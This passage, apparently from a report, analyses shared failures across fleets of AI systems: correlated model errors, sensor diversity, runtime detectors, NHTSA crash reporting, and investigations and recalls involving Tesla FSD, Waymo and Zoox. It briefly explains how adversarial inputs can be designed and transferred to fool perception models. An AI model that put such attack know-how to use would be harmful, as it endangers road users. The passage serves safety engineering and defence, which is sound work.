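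It is also hard to know which detector to believe when detectors disagree. Accepting every object that any detector reports adds false detections, and accepting only unanimous reports discards correct ones. Voting lost most of the theoretical benefit of combining detectors. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. A group of four reached 0.609 when at least half had to agree, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559.

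Shared training data and similar architectures are the most obvious reasons for the overlap. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler trained several kinds of model on the same set of images. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common type of image model, were strongly correlated, but they correlated only weakly with the errors of other types. The models were small and the researchers did not try to make them accurate, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be in a commercial system.

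The study also warns that hospitals could develop their own models for medicine doses from similar public data and then give many patients the wrong dose at the same time, even if no two hospitals used the same model. A regulator who looked only for copies of one product would miss such a common-mode failure.

There are larger studies of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to do so. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

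In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families only slightly reduced the correlation between two models' errors, from 0.42 to 0.38 in one measurement and from 0.36 to 0.30 in another.

The role of hard cases is less clear. Edge cases made the failures of AI-written programs coincide more often, as Knight and Leveson's explanation would predict. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, too little to explain the trend. If driving models follow the same trend as language models, β will rise as they improve. A second model would then prevent a smaller share of failures, though there would be fewer failures overall.

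### Different sensors and simple checkers

Adding a different kind of sensor gives a better reason to expect independent failures than adding a second model does. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts assuming independence for such isolated conditions, but not for software or calibration faults. A software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. A calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor still appears healthy. If the fault is in the shared software or the factory's calibration procedure, the whole fleet can have it.

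BMW took some of these dependencies into account in its system for slow motorway traffic. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified design with separate channels for camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on separate data. The developers also examined the training tools, since a fault there could affect all three networks.

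Each emergency-braking channel applies a simple rule about the safe distance to an obstacle, and the car brakes hard if at least two of these channels signal for it. A more sophisticated "comfort channel" normally drives the car, and the emergency brake intervenes only if that channel does not react enough. The safety case therefore does not depend on the comfort channel.

Even so, some conditions affect several parts of the car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car brakes later and needs more room to stop. Werling and colleagues warn that treating these two effects as independent could underestimate the risk.

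Developers can look for shared failures directly. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs one detector on camera images and another on lidar data, then sorts labelled objects by whether both, one or neither detected them. The objects that neither detected matter most, because no method of combining the two results can recover them. The search works only for labelled objects, so it misses situations absent from the recordings.

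The most dependable checkers need no perception. In a driver-assistance system, a limiter can cap how sharply the car steers, whatever the model outputs, and the driver can correct the moderate errors that remain. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its checker must detect whether the road is clear, and it may miss the same obstacle as the main model.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines several AI models, whose results go to a voter, with a separate fallback that uses simpler algorithms without AI. The fallback lets the vehicle continue with reduced capabilities. Its algorithms have different weaknesses from a neural network, but they can also make a car brake for harmless objects, and every car in the fleet will then brake for the same ones.

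Comparing two channels is most useful when the system can do something safe if they disagree. Knight and Leveson cite the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls ran two programs and disconnected if the results differed too much. This was safe because the aircraft could fly and land without them. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A diagnostic device can pass a disputed image to a doctor. A driverless car can stop, but many cars stopping at once can cause problems, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

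### Inputs that someone designs to deceive

An attacker can also create a trigger deliberately, for example by altering an object's appearance so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers call this an adversarial input. If one unit misclassifies the object, every copy probably will under similar conditions. The attacker can buy one car or device and experiment on it in private, so the fleet's operator will have no early failures to learn from.

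An input designed to cause an error in one model often also causes errors in others, even if the attacker has never had access to them. This is called transfer, and it probably has much the same causes as ordinary shared errors, since models with similar training data tend to rely on similar features of an image. Keeping the weights secret is therefore only a partial defence.

A β calculated from accidental failures is a poor guide to the risk from deliberate attacks. Two channels may rarely fail together in normal traffic, but an attacker will look for the inputs on which they do. Diversity still makes that search harder. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* cites earlier research in which diverse groups of models withstood adversarial inputs better. Using different sensors should help more, because an attacker would have to mislead a camera and a radar at the same time,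 and paint that confuses a camera may not change a radar echo.

### One version or several across the fleet

Mixing versions across a fleet limits the worst outcome more than it reduces the average. In the earlier example, a fleet of 3,000 cars had 39 failures, 3 before the operator recognised the defect and 36 during the repair. If only half the cars run the defective version, the failures during the repair fall to 18 and the total to 21. But if each of the two versions is as likely to be defective as the single version was, the expected total rises slightly, in the ratio of 42 (twice 21) to 39.

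The average rises because the operator has to discover each version's defects separately, which takes twice as many days with half as many cars per version. In a fleet of 3 million, the same three extra failures are negligible beside the 36,000 that occur during the repair. Splitting the fleet then halves the worst outcome while barely raising the expected number of failures. This assumes that the versions have different defects, since splitting the fleet has no benefit if both mishandle the same trigger.

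Each added version also reduces the evidence collected about the others. For the comparison with human drivers, two versions each need their own 275 million miles without a death, which takes twice as long when each runs on half the fleet. Engineers must also test every change twice, monitor two sets of failures and prepare two repairs. With the same budget, both versions may end up worse than a single one would have been.

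Hauge and colleagues note that diversity can also cause human error in maintenance, because technicians who work with more types of device see each type less often and become less familiar with it. This matters most for hospital equipment and older cars, which people still service by hand.

A second version lets the operator compare the two. If cars running each version pass the same roadworks and only one version goes wrong, engineers have strong evidence of a defect in that version. The operator can also withdraw half the fleet and keep the rest running, which is valuable when stopping everything would cause harm, as in a hospital that depends on one kind of device. Any operator that releases an update gradually has these advantages for a few days.

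Researchers who measured shared failures disagree more about what to recommend than about the facts. Ron and colleagues recommend N-version programming because it reduces failures on average and AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on it in systems that could endanger lives until there was more evidence, but they did not rule it out. Nogueira and colleagues consider several versions worthwhile only if they outperform the best single version.

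A robotaxi company with a few thousand cars is usually better off running one version of its model in all of them. It has barely enough mileage to assess a single model, and it can restrict or update all its cars within days. It gains more from putting different kinds of sensors and an independent checker in every car, because these can prevent failures without splitting the mileage between versions.

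A manufacturer with millions of units has enough mileage to test more than one version of its model, and a great deal to lose from a single defect. A second version is easier to justify if repairs take months to reach every owner. Different brands on the road already provide some of this diversity, unless they all buy their model from the same supplier.

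## Noticing a shared defect in the field

A repair can't start until someone notices the defect, and many failures are never reported to anyone who could recognise them. Reports come from the units, from companies legally required to report crashes, and from owners and bystanders. Each source misses different failures, and together they determine *q*, the share of events the operator notices.

### Logs and requests for help

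Many cars keep a short recording of their sensor data and software outputs and send it to the manufacturer after events such as an airbag deployment, hard braking or a driver suddenly taking over. There are too many recordings for staff to watch them all, so programs pass on only the ones that look serious. This can reveal near-misses that no driver would report.

However, a log records what the software computed, which may differ from what was on the road. If a model classifies a red light as green, the car drives through without braking and the log shows a green light. Unless the driver intervenes or something hits the car, nothing marks the recording as unusual. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) about Teslas that allegedly broke traffic laws, NHTSA therefore asked how the software had classified each signal, whether the classification was correct and whether it conflicted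 with the map. Checking whether a classification was correct usually means looking at the video.

Finding relevant complaints and field reports is slow. Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, but most of the results were about something else. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand in January 2026 and could read about 300 a day. It expected to analyse only ten confirmed incidents a week. At that pace, analysing the 80 complaints and reports that NHTSA already had would have taken eight weeks.

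Driverless cars also request remote assistance. If many cars request help at the same corner, the operator can learn within minutes that a signal has failed or that road works have changed the lanes. But a car sends a request only when its software registers uncertainty. If its model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the car sends no request, and such errors are the most likely to end in a collision.

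### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime detector compares sensor data with the model's training data while the car is driving. If the two differ a lot, the model may be wrong even though its output looks normal. SafeML is a family of such methods. Arshadizadeh and colleagues applied it to a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars following a human-driven car. A neural network in the cars recognizes traffic signs, and SafeML checks whether each image resembles the network's training images.

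The detector first measures how far the colour values in the new image are from those in the training images. It uses the Wasserstein distance,

*W(P, Q)* = the smallest possible average of |*x − y*|,

where each value *x* from the first set is paired with a value *y* from the second. If three training pixels have brightness 100, 110 and 120, and three pixels in a glare-filled image have 200, 210 and 220, the distance is 100.

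Even ordinary images differ somewhat, so the detector must test whether the distance is unusually large. It draws many random samples from the training data and measures their distances in the same way. The *p*-value is the share of samples at least as far away as the new image. If 4 samples out of 1,000 are that far away, *p* is 0.004.

The detector does this separately for red, green and blue, and raises an alarm if the smallest of the three *p*-values is 0.01 or less. The alarm goes into a Bayesian network, along with the car's speed, its distance from the car in front and the quality of its sensor readings. A Bayesian network is a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. This one assigns the car to one of six states. The car drives normally in the safest state and switches to a fallback, such as a reduced form of adaptive cruise control, in the most serious, "Critical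 ML Failure".

The threshold determines how often the detector raises a false alarm. For familiar images, each colour has about a 1% chance of falling below 0.01, so the three together cause false alarms on 1% to 3% of images, depending on how closely the colours vary together. Suppose the rate is 3% and a sign stays in view for 20 images. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Successive images are very similar, so the real chance is lower, but a car that slowed down at every alarm would still do so often. A lower threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more of the images that matter.

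A manufacturer cannot calculate from the threshold how many unfamiliar images the method will miss, because that depends on which ones the car encounters. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used a simulation to explore whether the method could improve safety, and did not focus on its real-time performance. A manufacturer would have to measure the miss rate on recordings from the road.

False alarms do less harm when an operator pools them across a fleet. If 1,000 cars each photograph a junction once and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the operator should expect about 20 alarms, give or take four or five. A hundred alarms would mean that something at the junction differs from the training data, even though no single alarm proves it.

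Comparing colours is suited to detecting glare and fog, which change the whole image. It would probably not have helped with the pickup in Phoenix, because the problem was the truck's angle and its colours were presumably ordinary. One version of SafeML compares the model's internal features instead of raw colours. Even then, the model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one.

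### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. By May 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025 and are stricter for an ADS.

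| Crash | Driver assistance | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above applies | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

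The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, even if it learns only through an unverified allegation in a complaint, lawsuit or news story.

NHTSA's order does not require companies to report near-misses. Waymo's eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 involved no collisions, so none had to be reported. Some commenters had asked NHTSA to add near-misses and total mileage to the order. The agency declined in May 2026 because of the extra work for companies, and described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that was not designed for comparing technologies. It can still request mileage once it has opened an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

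Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the mileage. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported a monthly record of 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The number may have risen because the software got worse, more people used it, or Tesla detected more of the crashes.

Comparing manufacturers is even harder. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars with driver assistance send little or no data after a crash. The manufacturer may learn of the crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company with good data links can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often.

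Good data links can also fail. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, often in one large batch. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked about faulty communication modules in the cars, outages in Tesla's databases, and data sources that had not been identifying crashes as intended.

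A fault of this kind is itself a common-mode failure. If a communication module or a database query stops working, the manufacturer misses crashes across the fleet, and the falling number of reports looks like an improvement in safety.

### Complaints and other people's cameras

Owners can report behaviour that caused no crash. NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with 58 incidents, 44 of which came from complaints to the regulator. But none of the nine crashes in its investigation of Teslas in glare, fog and dust came from complaints. This is probably because anyone can see a car run a red light, while a driver in fog may blame the weather and not know that the software should have given a warning.

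Bystanders' recordings of a car do not depend on the car's own perception. In Austin, for example, school-bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars passing stopped buses. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and none of the four reported incidents involved a crash (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

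A video can prove that a car did something wrong, but it seldom shows which software version was running. If the car is privately owned, the video may not even show whether the human or the software was driving. Cameras are also concentrated in cities and around popular new services, so a defect that appears on rural roads at night can go unrecorded for a long time.

### Recognising one defect in many events

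Separate reports become evidence of a defect when someone finds what they have in common. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets and intersections. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

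NHTSA first sorted the reports by what the car had done. Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that a car did not stop properly at a red light, did not stay stopped, or displayed the wrong signal colour. In six more cases, reported under the Standing General Order, a car drove into an intersection on red and crashed, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Twenty-two reports described cars entering or trying to enter lanes for oncoming traffic, and 11 described cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports appear in more than one group.

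In at least some of the red-light cases, the car stopped completely before driving on. A car that had failed to detect the signal would probably not have stopped, so the behavior fits better with an error about when the light changed or which light applied to the car's lane, although NHTSA has not named a cause.

Working with the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police, NHTSA found that several of the incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". If the 25 red-light reports had been spread at random over 100,000 equally busy intersections, the chance that any two would share an intersection would be only about 0.3%, since there are 300 ways to choose two of the reports. Real intersections differ in traffic, and a commuter who passes the same one every day can file several complaints about it, so the real chance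 is somewhat higher. Still, a repeated failure at one place is useful to engineers because they can drive a test car there and change one condition at a time until the failure disappears.

NHTSA understood that Tesla had "since taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but did not describe the action. If the cause was an error in the map of that intersection, correcting the map would have fixed the problem. If the model misreads a certain arrangement of signals, a correction for Joppa alone leaves the defect in every car, and the same failure could happen at other intersections with that arrangement. A local fix would also remove the one known place where engineers could reproduce the failure, and stop the cluster of reports that drew attention to it.

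Investigators need to know what each car was running to tell whether a shared failure comes from the software, the map or the location. The December 2025 request to Tesla covers the FSD version, map version, time and exact coordinates of every incident. If cars with several FSD versions fail at one intersection, the cause is probably the map or the intersection's layout. Failures confined to one version suggest a problem with that version.

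The number of incidents involving each version depends partly on how many cars run it. If 90% of the fleet runs the newest release, about 90% of incidents will involve that release even if it is no worse than the others. NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, which investigators can compare with the dates of new releases.

By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. The rise is weak evidence of a growing problem, since news of an investigation prompts owners to complain about older incidents. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to convert its crash logs and videos into a readable format and hand them over (NHTSA, 2026). It extended the deadline to 13 April, more than six months after opening the investigation, for Tesla's own analyses and its list of software changes.

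### The reduced-visibility investigation

NHTSA's other large FSD investigation concerns software that is meant to detect, at runtime, when the cameras' view has deteriorated. FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla developed the software when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and sent it to the cars as an update. The software allegedly fails to recognise glare, fog or dust and to warn the driver in time.

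Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In October 2024 NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, which covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars and four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that a car struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes and that another crash caused an injury.

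On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, still with one death, and an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

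NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's own analysis concluded that the updated detector might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one. In March, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

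A camera-only system has an inherent difficulty detecting that its images have deteriorated, because those images are also its main evidence of the deterioration. Fog can hide a car and leave a plausible picture of an empty road, and FSD uses no radar to check the picture against. NHTSA recounts that on an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Glare is only one of the conditions under investigation.

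The count of nine crashes may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. One of the first four crashes is also on the 2025 audit's list of possibly late reports. The defect is also hard to find in a database. If the software did not register the poor visibility, the log contains no entry for it, so a search for low-visibility crashes will miss the cases that matter most.

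On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Making an alert less noticeable reduces the annoyance of false alarms but makes real warnings easier to miss.

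In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards. For two versions of the detector, NHTSA wants the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. Nobody can calculate these error rates from a list of crashes, because it leaves out the occasions on which the detector worked.

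NHTSA also wants background material for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It lists 15 public statements about FSD, including Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the March upgrade. On 6 August, almost 22 months into the investigation, NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These included the requests for the full list of crashes, the radar material and the changes to false braking. Most of the cars had presumably received several new versions of FSD since the investigation began, so NHTSA was partly investigating software that few people still used.

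### A sepsis model and the monitoring of medical devices

A medical model can go wrong without anything like a crash. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

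The researchers measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

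The hospital saw about eight sepsis cases a day, enough to find the problem within three days. If it had expected the model to detect 80% of cases, it should have seen alerts for about 16 of the first 20 patients with sepsis. At the measured rate, it would have seen alerts for about seven, a gap far too large to be chance. But someone had to compare the alerts with the diagnoses, because an individual doctor is unlikely to notice a missing alert, and doctors treat many of the missed patients anyway.

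American rules for reporting medical device problems have the same weakness. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. But a model that scores patients slightly too low in every hospital may never cause an event that anyone attributes to it.

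The FDA has been moving towards regular measurement. In draft guidance of January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to include a plan for monitoring performance when they apply to sell an AI device. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in use, and how to detect a decline when patients, equipment or clinical practice change. Comparing inputs with the training data, as SafeML does, can give an early hint of such a change. But only patients' outcomes show whether the model has become less accurate, and for a slow disease such as cancer, these may not be known for years.

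## Restricting or stopping a fleet until it can be repaired

An operator that has recognised a defect may still need weeks to repair the model. In the meantime, it can keep its units away from the trigger, make each encounter with the trigger less dangerous, or take the units out of service. In the earlier example, a fleet of 3,000 units with 3 failures a day had 36 failures during a 12-day repair. If the operator prevents 90% of encounters with the trigger from the first day, the fleet has about 4 failures instead. If the operator takes two days to decide, the fleet has about 9, 6 of them before the restriction starts.

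### What an operator can restrict

An operator can keep most of its service running by excluding only certain roads, weather or hours. Crews do much of their freeway work at night, so an operator whose cars misjudge road works could keep the cars off freeways after dark and still use freeways by day. This works only if the operator can predict where and when the conditions that cause the failure will occur. Excluding all freeways requires less prediction than excluding only those with scheduled works, but it affects more trips. Cars that avoid freeways also drive farther on city streets, among pedestrians and junctions.

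Lower speeds help even if nobody can describe exactly what triggers the failure. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs only about 39% of the distance it would need at 40 mph, and a collision does less damage. But a slow car on a freeway endangers the traffic behind it, and slowing down achieves little if the car still drives into the hazard.

An operator can also require a person to confirm before a car does something the model does badly. Specific situations, such as cones near the lane, should trigger the check rather than the model's uncertainty, because a defective model may register none. People make mistakes too, as when a remote assistant in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer, and every check takes staff time.

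Switching off a function works well for driver assistance, because the human can drive without it. It is also one of the few measures available to a manufacturer whose cars are privately owned, since the manufacturer can't tell owners where to drive. Similarly, a hospital can switch off a model that predicts sepsis and rely on its doctors' judgement. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so switching off its driving software means stopping the car.

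Stopping the whole fleet requires no understanding of the defect, so it is the best choice when failures could be fatal, nobody knows what triggers them, and the units can stop safely. But it is also the most expensive choice, and for some medical devices it would deprive patients of treatment.

### Floods that arrive before the warning

Waymo's flood recall relied on keeping its cars out of bad weather. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars drove into flood water in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo described the defect as cars slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to The Next Web, the software had no rule that forced a stop for water in the car's path.

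From the day of the incident, Waymo kept its fleet away from flood-prone conditions. It also paused its service in San Antonio, and four days after the incident its Safety Board decided on a recall. The restrictions lowered *r*, the number of floods each car would meet, but left *p* unchanged, so a car that met a flood was still as likely to drive into it.

That is apparently what happened in Atlanta on 20 May. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, according to the local newspaper AJC (2026), and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. It reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo told AJC that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. A restriction based on weather can't cover floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper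 asked how a car would respond to one.

Waymo suspended service in several cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, because of the storms. It was still working on the final remedy. NHTSA had noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied a remedy, and had told the company to describe one in an amended report.

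Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, five months after the flood. Before that, its cars had driven there for a few weeks without customers. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had improved the software's ability to detect flood water and adjust the route, and had changed its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain. These changes should lower both *p* and *r*, but it is unclear whether they amount to the final remedy NHTSA asked for.

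Heavy rain still stops the service. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes the suspension that followed. Stopping for water is much safer than driving into it, but a stopped car can still block the street.

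### Why the first freeway restriction failed

Waymo restricted its freeway driving several times in 2026, and more incidents followed each time it relaxed the limits or relied on a partial measure.

| Date (2026) | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restrictions until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures and response to them |
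| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Restrictions until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | New software for all driverless cars; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | A change on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 and 10 November | Three cars enter a closure near Burlingame; another tries to pass police who are holding back traffic | California bars Waymo from its freeways from 11 November; Waymo then leaves freeways nationwide |

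All six April incidents involved planned closures in one city, so a lack of information about them was a natural explanation. An operator can ask road authorities for closure schedules and add them to its map. Waymo called its April measures "operational mitigations" in its filing with NHTSA, and it lifted the restrictions once those measures were in place.

The Bay Area cars then drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the driving software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of closures would not correct either error. Waymo had lifted the first restriction because it had a workaround, but it had not established why the cars drove into closed roads.

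In April, the cars drove past closure signs. A human driver who has never heard of a closure can still obey the sign, so the cars failed to recognize closures and also lacked information about them.

The restriction may also have covered too small an area. Waymo did not specify the area in its filing, but The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the limits applied only in Phoenix. If so, the restriction never took the Bay Area cars off the freeways, although Waymo later estimated that all 3,871 recalled systems had the defect. Restricting cars in only one city makes little sense when the fault is in software that every car runs, rather than in the map of that city.

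The decision was harder in April than it looks now, because taking every car off every freeway would have disrupted trips in several cities over incidents that had all happened in one. But Waymo could have excluded freeways everywhere for a few days while it looked for the cause, then reopened them city by city. This would have disrupted some trips, but Waymo would not have had to guess what triggered the incidents.

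Waymo handled the second restriction more cautiously. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and a week later it decided on a recall. Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one by mistake.

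Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of them had the new software. The wider reopening probably took longer, since KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a two-month pause and reported its end in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles on 30 July.

After eight more incidents in the autumn, Waymo again tried to keep its cars away from the conditions that triggered the failure. On 6 November it made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off construction site on US Route 101. The next day, according to Rivers, another car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly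 onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that a spokesman called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November.

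An operator can estimate how long a reopened road must stay free of incidents to provide good evidence of improvement. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. If the incidents were independent and the rate had not changed, the chance of none in 14 days would be about 5%. Two weeks without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, would therefore be good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth would take ten times as long, about four and a half months. If only a quarter of the cars return at first, both periods become four times as long.

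Even these periods are too short, because incidents are not independent: three cars can enter the same closure within minutes. Road works also change with the season, so a period without incidents may only mean that the cars encountered few closures. An operator should also count the closures its cars handled correctly.

### One car in the smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had only 105 cars when one drove into the scene of a fire on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not yet placed cones. The empty car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox found no injuries.

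While it worked on the software, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. This has the same weakness as Waymo's flood restrictions, because a car can reach a fire before anyone has reported it to the company. Zoox filed the recall on 8 July. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reported that the company released an update to all 105 cars in the week of 17 July. The interim measure therefore had to last less than four weeks. Waymo's flood restrictions were still the only remedy a month after they began, when one of its cars got stuck in Atlanta.

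Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but that is less reassuring than it would be for a larger fleet. In similar use, Zoox's 105 cars would meet a given trigger about 36 times less often than Waymo's 3,791, so a defect that caused three incidents a month in Waymo's fleet would cause about one a year in Zoox's. A small operator therefore has good reason to act on a single event, as Zoox did, and to look for the same weakness in other kinds of poor visibility.

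### When many cars stop at once

During San Francisco's blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops and occasionally asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), but some cars froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo acknowledged the backlog of requests, but its cause is open to dispute. Koopman blamed the company's operational management, while Waymo promised to strengthen the software. Both can be right, because a backlog forms when cars send more requests than the staff can answer. The 7,000 signals do not settle the dispute, since a car can pass dozens of dark signals correctly and still block a junction at the next one.

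Suppose 800 cars are on the road in a blackout (the figures here are illustrative, not Waymo's). Each car requests confirmation once per ten minutes of driving, and 20 staff each answer one request a minute. At first the cars send 80 requests a minute and the staff answer 20, so nearly 60 cars are waiting after the first minute.

The queue then grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no further requests. It stops growing when 600 cars are waiting and 200 are driving, since those 200 send 20 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. At that rate, each car waits half an hour for permission to drive another ten minutes.

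The number of cars still driving after *t* minutes is

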